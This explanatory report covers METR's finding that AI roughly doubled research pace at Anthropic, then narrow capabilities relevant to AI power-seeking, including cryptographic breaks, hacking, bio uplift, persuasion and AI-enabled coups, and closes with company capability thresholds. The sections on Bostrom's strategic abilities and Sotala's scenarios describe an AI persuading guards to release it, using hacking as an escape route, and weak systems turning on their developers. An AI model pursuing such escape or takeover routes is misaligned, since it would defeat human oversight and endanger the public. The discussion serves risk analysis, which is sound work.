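The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

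The main evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

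A faster pace does not by itself show that AI caused it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident the reason was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate warrants caution. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation is that the index understated the ability of Anthropic's older models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says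 much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Estimates of the pace of AI progress depend heavily on whether they include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when the Mythos model appeared, and otherwise no change in pace. That view is much harder to reconcile with the internal models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

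The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026. Mowshowitz had expected something like METR's figure and says it fits what OpenAI has been saying about its own research. In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. Those goals don't show how much AI has sped up OpenAI's research, and METR's study covers only Anthropic.

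### What a doubling implies

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must be helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, works backward from METR's figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. More computing would have brought part of the progress anyway, so software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. If labor and computing matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it, she estimates a fourfold to ninefold increase in labor. Sustaining the faster pace takes even more labor as the easier ideas run out, and her rough estimate for October is tenfold.

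Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to tenfold, although such reports have been unreliable before.

Her estimate is also relevant to the dispute over computing. If σ = 0.5 and labor and computing started out equally important, even unlimited labor could only double research output, so software could not improve 2.5 times as fast. If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, computing has been less of a bottleneck than the more pessimistic models imply. That conclusion would be weaker if Anthropic had also greatly increased its computing for experiments.

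If AI made research permanently twice as fast, progress would be quicker but would not keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating, as in an intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI must speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next one. The September 2026 review judged that the productivity gains from automation had not reached that level but were probably approaching it.

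Cotra thinks the gains could compound very rapidly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones. One year of faster progress could mean that gains are starting to compound, or that better tools produced a single large gain. By late 2027, the pace should be well above double if gains are compounding, and roughly unchanged if the gain was a single one.

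*AI 2027* has held up fairly well so far. Its speed-ups apply only to algorithms, so they should be compared with Cotra's estimate for software, which is 2.5 to 3 times. The scenario reaches that level around January 2027, so Mowshowitz describes events as several months ahead of the scenario. This is only weak evidence about the larger speed-ups, which depend on abilities AI does not yet have.

### From AI research to everything else

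Rapid progress in AI research would transform the world only if it led to progress in other fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it would, even without a software explosion. They estimated in 2025 that better software and new chips together could increase the number of AIs doing research about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grew by about 4 percent. If AI and human research effort were equal one year, their total would be 13 times as large the next. They expect this growth to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

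They think growth could continue for some time, since the largest training runs could still grow about 10,000-fold before power supplies and other limits stopped them. Progress would be slowest in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

People would not make decisions any faster either. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events compressed into a decade, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the US would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

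## Narrower capabilities that could still change the world

AI research is a narrow skill that could have very wide effects, and it is probably not the only one. For example, an AI could find a flaw in the mathematics behind online banking and still be bad at cooking, telling jokes or planning a wedding. Gaps like these, which people often cite as a reason not to worry about AI, are reassuring only if the feared outcome depends on the missing skill.

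### How one strength makes up for another

When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, it examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov could consider only a few, so he needed excellent judgment about which moves deserved his attention. His judgment was almost certainly better than Deep Blue's, but Deep Blue could examine so many positions that it needed much less skill at choosing which ones to examine. A program can therefore beat a grandmaster without a grandmaster's intuition, even though people rely on that intuition to play at that level.

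In research, an AI could also make up for worse ideas by testing more of them. Suppose a good scientist's ideas work one time in five and an AI's only one time in a hundred. If the AI can test 20 ideas for what it costs the scientist to test one, it will have as many successes, on average, for the same money. This is plausible for cheap experiments on a computer, but not for experiments that need a particle accelerator.

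In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, mostly by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, a threat KataGo failed to detect. The attacking program was otherwise so weak at Go that amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, then learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

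A missing skill can still matter if an opponent finds and exploits it. But professionals had been losing to Go programs like KataGo for years without finding this gap. The researchers found it by having their program play a huge number of practice games against an opponent that never changed. People defending a power grid against an AI would not get so many attempts.

### Bostrom's six strategic abilities

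In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter most in a struggle for power. He chose them for what they would let an AI achieve, so the list leaves out most of what people can do, including nearly everything that needs a body. The table shows what an AI would gain from each ability alone and what it would still need.

| Ability | What it would give its holder | What would still be missing |
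|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | A way to become more intelligent, and so perhaps to gain the other five | Computing power and time |
| Strategy | Plans that reach distant goals despite intelligent opposition | Anyone or anything to carry out the plans |
| Persuasion | Human helpers, including guards who might release a confined AI | Helpers with useful skills or positions |
| Hacking | Stolen money and computing power, an escape route, and control of other people's machines | Control of anything that isn't connected to a computer |
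| Technology research | New weapons, surveillance systems and other inventions | Factories, materials and tests |
| Economic productivity | Money to buy influence, services and hardware | Sellers willing to deal with it |

Several of these abilities complement each other. For example, an AI that was brilliant at strategy could do little without followers, but if it could also earn money, it could hire people. An AI with two or three of these abilities might therefore be much more powerful than an AI with just one.

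Bostrom thought it unclear whether an AI could have some of these abilities for long without gaining all of them. Events in 2026 suggest that it can, at least for a while. AI systems have become very good at finding security flaws but are still poor at judgment and long-term planning in ordinary office work.

### Decisive and major strategic advantage

Bostrom was mainly interested in whether an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority over all rivals to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that how much superiority is enough depends on the situation. A technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because the winner might have to be safe from every existing or future attack.

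Under this definition, even an AI that killed most of humanity and destroyed itself in the process would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, because it would not have dominated anyone. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) therefore defines a major strategic advantage as enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more.

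This threshold is much lower. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so even a virus, which has no intelligence, has met it. Sotala similarly notes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a third world war if they were authorized to use a nuclear power's arsenal.

A major strategic advantage also requires fewer abilities. Sotala calls the necessary ones "crucial capabilities" and discusses three: biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. An AI with only the abilities needed to take over the world would be as dangerous as a superintelligence, even if it failed at most other things. How good it must be at them depends partly on what others can do. For instance, a given skill at designing pathogens is less dangerous in a world that can detect outbreaks early and make vaccines quickly.

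An AI might also act well before it was likely to win. If several AIs have conflicting goals, each risks losing to another by waiting until it is sure of success. Sotala imagines many weak systems that turn on their developers despite poor odds, because they expect even worse odds later, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. This scenario requires AIs with harmful goals and some ability to plan, but none of them has to be capable of taking over the world.

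### Tasks that confer power

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, proposed a criterion between these positions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). An AI has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. He thought the most dangerous systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

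The criterion is useful because it lets us ignore most human abilities. But someone can be the best at a task that confers power without having power. The world's best military strategist, for example, may be a retired professor who commands no troops. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people worried about AI should focus less on a system's intelligence and more on its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Power also takes time, as well as money, equipment and cooperation, which the people who can provide them may refuse to give.

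Sotala argues that people may willingly hand over control to an AI. A company could put an AI in charge because its competitors have done so, or because it is confident that the AI is safe. An AI could even have effective control while officially only giving advice, if its advice had never been wrong and no manager wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. This argument is convincing for companies, which already let software make many decisions. It is less convincing if the AI has a goal its owners would object to, since they could stop cooperating once they noticed.

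Carlsmith's criterion also leaves out AI that is no better than the best people but far cheaper or more numerous. Karnofsky's argument from numbers is about this kind of AI. The evidence from particular fields includes cases of exceptional skill and cases where the only advantage is a low price.

### Cryptography

Mathematical skill turns into power most directly in encryption. Much of encryption relies on problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve, such as finding two large prime numbers from their product. For most of these problems, nobody has proved that they are hard. People trust them because experts have tried for decades to solve them and failed, but that became a weaker reason for trust in 2026.

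In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents that was meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the work on HAWK took the model about 60 hours, and the AES attack applied to a version with seven rounds of scrambling. The standard version with the same key length has ten. Neither attack affected any system in use.

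As in pure mathematics, easy checking helped. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone could run the attack code on a weaker version of HAWK and see within hours that it recovered the secret keys. The AES result only sped up an attack that is still impractical to run, so nobody could confirm it just by running it. A Lean proof can help in such cases, but an expert still has to check that the theorem states the intended claim.

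The later discoveries concern cryptography that people rely on now. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some of it. In its statement, the NSA linked the discoveries to the newest models' ability to solve famous problems in mathematics, and said the discoveries are not an "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

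Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, because those rely on different mathematics. The companies have not published their methods or named the algorithms.

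Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security". He also said people should not worry about their bank accounts.

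Many people confused this discovery with research Anthropic had published on November 30 about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum methods. That research described a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. Whitehouse said the two were "not in the same ballpark", and the companies say the new weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice research.

Outsiders have little other evidence. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that academic cryptographers have mostly kept quiet and that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on December 3 that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. AI could still have made a serious discovery, because a real weakness can be useless in practice.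 A way to recover a 128-bit key in 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a sensation among cryptographers, but a machine that took 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to finish.

The best public evidence that the discovery matters is how the companies are responding. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods several years from now, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Eight large technology companies support a faster move. A cryptography researcher quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* said such a warning from the NSA was quite rare.

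Even with a complete break, an attacker would still have to intercept messages, find the important ones and act on them. British codebreakers read much of Germany's secret military traffic in the Second World War, which helped the Allies a great deal, but they still needed armies to act on what they learned. Replacements for the weak algorithms already exist, and Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. The danger is greatest for old equipment that nobody updates, and for secrets that an enemy recorded years ago and can decrypt once a method exists.

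### Hacking

Most hackers rely on stolen passwords, known software flaws and machines left unprotected, rather than breaking encryption. AI has made this kind of hacking more common but not much more ingenious.

In November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacks. But AI agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. An exposed password that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes.

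When attacks become cheaper, criminals can profit from many more targets. A criminal makes money on average if the chance of success times the payoff is more than the cost of an attempt. If one attempt in 50 succeeds and each costs $1,000, only targets worth more than $50,000 are worth attacking. If the cost falls to $10, the threshold drops to $500, and almost every small business is worth more than that to an attacker. Far more people then need good security, even though the criminal is no more skilled.

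Defenders have some advantages too. The NCSC says current attacks of this kind are easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Defenders can also use AI to find the flaws they need to fix. However, David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet reliable enough. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that attackers' goals will stay much the same while their speed, scale and efficiency increase.

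KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two of the most capable AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The test's designers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. The NCSC called the result a significant step up. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already said in September that its Astra model reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI initially limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

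According to Martin, the attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn were cheap largely because hacking software, cheap open models and illegally resold access to models are widely available. If open models catch up with the systems that solved the institute's test, attackers will be able to get the same skill at a low price. More than 100 companies presumably had this in mind when they warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. Hospitals and water plants are among the likely targets, and many of them replace their equipment slowly.

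Hacking could give an attacker a major strategic advantage if it shut down essential services in many countries for weeks. It seems much less likely to give a decisive one, since people can disconnect machines, repair them by hand and fight back by other means.

### Biology

The gap between causing a catastrophe and taking over the world is widest in biology, because a pathogen could kill millions without giving its maker control of anything. The main near-term worry is that AI could help people without the necessary training do what only specialists can do now. Researchers have tested this in controlled trials, and the results depend heavily on whether participants had to write answers or do laboratory work.

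Early trials found no clear evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks. In a 2024 study by OpenAI, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about biological threats, half of them with GPT-4 and the internet and half with the internet alone. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a RAND study the same year, teams planned a biological attack, and there was again no significant difference between those with and without a language model.

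Newer models gave more help with written work. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, people scored an average of 25 percent on a planning task without AI and 63 percent with Claude Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models answered about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet. The novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

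The benefit of AI was less clear in laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran a randomized trial with 153 novices, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Over eight weeks, participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled work with viruses. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the central tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the results were pooled, the best estimate was that participants with AI had 1.4 times the success rate of the internet-only group on a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6.

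The laboratory trial is the most relevant of these because someone who can explain a technique may still be unable to perform it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. All of these trials, however, used models that were out of date by late 2026, so they are probably a poor guide to what current systems could add. The laboratory trial's participants were also beginners. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialized knowledge might gain much more from AI, but there is little evidence about such people.

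Designing a pathogen worse than any in nature would take far more skill than helping someone repeat known work, and nobody has shown that AI can design one. In either case, the damage would also depend on defenses such as monitoring, vaccines and clean indoor air, which governments can improve without knowing exactly what AI can do.

### Persuasion

Bostrom imagined an AI so persuasive that it could talk its guards into releasing it. Nobody has measured anything like that, but experiments have tested whether a short conversation with an AI changes people's political views. They found moderate effects on each person, though these are large by the standards of political advertising.

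The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the average conversation moved people about 9 points toward the AI's side. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people about 16 points, and moved those who had disagreed at the start 26 points. In one set of conversations, a little over a third of the effect remained a month later.

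The study also found that training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51 percent, and telling it to use facts and evidence raised it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the message to the individual made much less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. In the most persuasive setting, about 30 percent of the factual claims were wrong.

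People's opinions of candidates are harder to change than their opinions on issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to an AI before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. The shift toward Harris was roughly four times the effect of typical video advertisements in earlier elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points.

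An AI that can persuade voters could decide a close election. Suppose a conversation with it changes the votes of 3 people in 100, and a campaign gets a tenth of the electorate to have one. Then 0.3 percent of voters switch sides, which changes the margin by 0.6 points, about Joe Biden's margin in Wisconsin in 2020.

The hard part would be getting a tenth of the electorate to have the conversation. Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention, whereas most voters would close the chat window. Rival campaigns could use the same models, so some of the effects would cancel out. AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, talking to GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and the change lasted at least two months.

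The models did this mostly by giving people a lot of relevant information, politely and tirelessly, which didn't require superhuman charm. Skilled human campaigners can do that too, but a party can't hire ten million of them.

### Protein structures

A narrow system can also change a whole field for the better. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which could only predict these shapes, won a contest to predict protein structures that had not yet been published. Its median score was 92 out of 100, and the organizers considered a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results.

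By July 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had put AlphaFold's predicted structures for over 200 million proteins in a free database. Experimenters had worked out about 190,000 structures in the previous half century. Biologists now usually look up a predicted structure before they start an experiment. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

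Researchers who use AlphaFold still need experiments. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared its predictions with experimental data and concluded that they are best treated as hypotheses. Even in the parts where AlphaFold was most confident, errors were about twice as large as in good experimental structures, and about a tenth of those parts had errors serious enough to mislead someone designing a drug. Researchers also can't learn much from a single predicted shape about how a protein moves or what happens when a drug blocks it in a living person.

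The time it takes to develop a medicine hasn't fallen much. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, usually because they cause harm or don't work well enough. If finding a protein's structure took up 5 percent of a drug project, Amdahl's law implies that getting it instantly would shorten the project by only 5 percent. The larger gains would come from choosing better targets and designing drugs that nobody could design before, and these gains will take years to show up in the number of approved medicines.

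The success may also be hard to repeat. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known structures that scientists had shared publicly since the 1970s, and the contest provided a clear and fair test. Few problems in biology come with so much reliable data, which is a reason to expect narrow systems to transform some parts of science long before others.

### Soldiers and officials

Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and ordered elite troops to prepare to storm the Russian parliament building. Commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials, so that a small group would no longer need their consent.

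They identify three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally, which would obey orders that a human officer would refuse. Someone could secretly build loyalties into AI systems that other people trust and use, including in the army. Or a few people, perhaps in a single AI company, could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Exclusive access is dangerous mainly when the systems are exceptionally skilled, but competent systems may be enough for the other two dangers.

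Some of this work, such as that of a secret police force, takes little brilliance. East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 employees for 16 million people, as well as a large network of informers. A language model that read 5,000 words of messages a day for each of 16 million people would process about 107 billion tokens daily. At ten cents per million tokens, a plausible price for a small model, this would cost around $11,000 a day. The model would make many mistakes, as the Stasi did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judged that whether governments use AI surveillance to suppress dissent depends more on politics than on technology.

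Soldiers are harder to replace than clerks, because robots would need to hold streets, guard buildings and repair each other. A country would have to buy large numbers of them before they could outmatch its human soldiers, which would take years and be difficult to hide. Other institutions could also use their own AI to detect a plot.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could even strengthen the check on coups if developers train it to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and if outsiders can inspect it for hidden loyalties. Much would then depend on one design decision. In a human army, thousands of soldiers each decide whether to obey, and some will refuse, but copies of one model would probably all make the same choice.

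### Which need superhuman skill

The table ranks these capabilities by how much skill they need, starting with the most demanding.

| Capability | Skill required | Main obstacle besides skill |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a pathogen worse than any in nature | Probably beyond the best humans | Laboratory work and testing |
| Breaking cryptography in wide use | Beyond the best humans, in one branch of mathematics | Targets can switch to newer methods |
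| Transforming a field of science | Often superhuman at one task | Data and experiments |
| Helping people repeat known dangerous biology | That of a good specialist and teacher | Hands-on skill and materials |
| Replacing soldiers | Competent and very reliable | Robots in large numbers |
| Changing votes | That of a good campaigner | People's attention |
| Ordinary hacking | Competent | Well-maintained defenses |
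| Mass surveillance | Basic reading comprehension | Access to private messages, and political will |

The order is uncertain, especially in the middle. The top three rows are things that only need to be achieved once, so one success can be enough even if it is expensive. The bottom three are tasks that must be done many times, so a system has to be cheap but can fail often. Replacing soldiers also means doing a task many times, but frequent failures would not be acceptable, because a robot that even occasionally fires at the wrong people could turn the rest of the army against whoever sent it.

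Once any model can do a task, companies usually find ways to run such models more cheaply, and open models gain the same ability within months. Capabilities near the bottom of the table may therefore become widespread before anyone develops those at the top, and a test that measures only exceptional ability would miss these lower capabilities.

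## Capability thresholds in company rules and law

A company that wants to act before its AI becomes dangerous has to decide which abilities it would consider dangerous, how it will find out whether a model has them, and what it will do if one does. The leading AI companies have published rules covering these decisions since 2023, and governments have begun to require such rules.

One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is for AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic tests its models for this ability and, for those that have it, promises to maintain filters that block dangerous answers, vet anyone it exempts from the filters, reward people who find ways around them, and guard the model against theft. This is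 why it offers one model in two forms, as described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and hacking. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to organizations that Anthropic has approved.

A company can set a sensible threshold, notice that a model has reached it and still fail to do what it promised. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic introduced its biological filters in May 2025 but did not run them on its contractors' chats until April 2026. The company disclosed the gap itself in August.

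### Three companies' thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each danger. "High" means that a model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" means that it could open new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 rules with OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

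| Field and company | Threshold | Main test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry: Anthropic | Significant help with known weapons for people with basic training; at a second level, replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons | Trials with experts, then judgment | Filters, vetted access and security, covering more uses at the second level |
| Biology and chemistry: OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices with known weapons. Critical: enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new one | Questions, laboratory troubleshooting and expert probing | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
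| Biology and chemistry: Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Early warning tests, then a fuller assessment | Stronger security, and a reviewed safety argument before release |
| Cyberattack: Anthropic | None | Hacking tests, but no threshold | None in the policy |
| Cyberattack: OpenAI | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Hacking contests and simulated networks | As for biology |
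| Cyberattack: Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Early warning tests | As for biology |
| AI research: Anthropic | Replacing all its researchers and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or AI progress doubling in pace, plausibly because of AI | The trend in a combined capability score, then judgment | Much stronger security and monitoring, and outside review of risk reports |
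| AI research: OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Coding and research tasks | High: strong security. Critical: safeguards during development |
| AI research: Google DeepMind | Substantially faster AI progress than in the past, or AI that can do the work of any Google team improving AI at similar cost | Early warning tests | Stronger security, and a safety review that also covers large-scale internal use |

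Anthropic and OpenAI set almost the same two thresholds for biological weapons, one for helping beginners with known weapons and one for helping experts with new ones. Google DeepMind's wording is harder to test. To decide whether a model adds expected harm "on a severe scale", someone has to estimate what the model can do, how many people would try to misuse it and how many would succeed.

Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattack capability. This is surprising, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as the strongest models at hacking that the company had released. Anthropic filters dangerous hacking requests, but the policy does not specify how good at hacking a model must be before the company has to do more. Outsiders therefore cannot accuse it of failing to act when a model reaches that level.

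### Which thresholds models have reached

In May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic began treating its models as though they had reached the first biological threshold, because it could no longer rule this out. By September 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the second threshold. In November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, and also judged that the model did not cross the threshold for AI research.

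OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and as High for cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In September it rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that two of its Gemini 2.5 models had set off early warnings, one for cyberattacks and one for weapons of mass destruction. These warnings are meant to come before a model reaches a critical capability level, to leave time to prepare.

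The companies often act before they are sure that a model has reached a threshold. This is cautious, but when a company says its model has reached one, it can mean either that tests found the ability or that tests did not rule it out.

### When the verdict is a judgment

Anthropic sets an unusually precise threshold for AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress. In the company's example, computing and the efficiency of algorithms each increase threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold advance. At double the pace, two ninefold advances fit into one year, which makes an 81-fold advance. In these terms, METR's October estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace is a 65-fold advance, with a confidence interval from 27-fold to about 470-fold. Because that range extends both below and above 81-fold, the best available measurement was too imprecise to show whether the company had crossed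 its threshold.

The pace of progress is only one of the conditions. Anthropic compares it with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that AI caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to Anthropic's decision, made only days after METR's report, that the threshold had not been met. He thinks such decisions are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he considers most of them good. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic can just about defend its answer, but a different answer would have been at least as reasonable.

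Anthropic has promised to delay its AI if it concludes that it has crossed this threshold, or is about to, and that no competitor will do so soon. The delay would last as long as Anthropic needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The company would also have to arrange an outside review if it removed important information from a public risk report. Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been met, so it would be deciding whether to slow its own work.

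The first of Anthropic's two routes to this threshold is for AI to replace all its researchers. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objects that Anthropic's argument in its February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

The biology thresholds have no numerical cutoff. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to work with the model on difficult scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work. Mowshowitz agrees that this falls short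 of the second threshold, but wants to know what score would have met it. Without such a figure, a model could pass the threshold through a series of modest improvements without any single result seeming alarming.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when models get nearly everything right. It can then show that a model is good, but not by how much it exceeds what the test requires. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to rule out an ability, because the most reassuring evidence is a task that the model fails.

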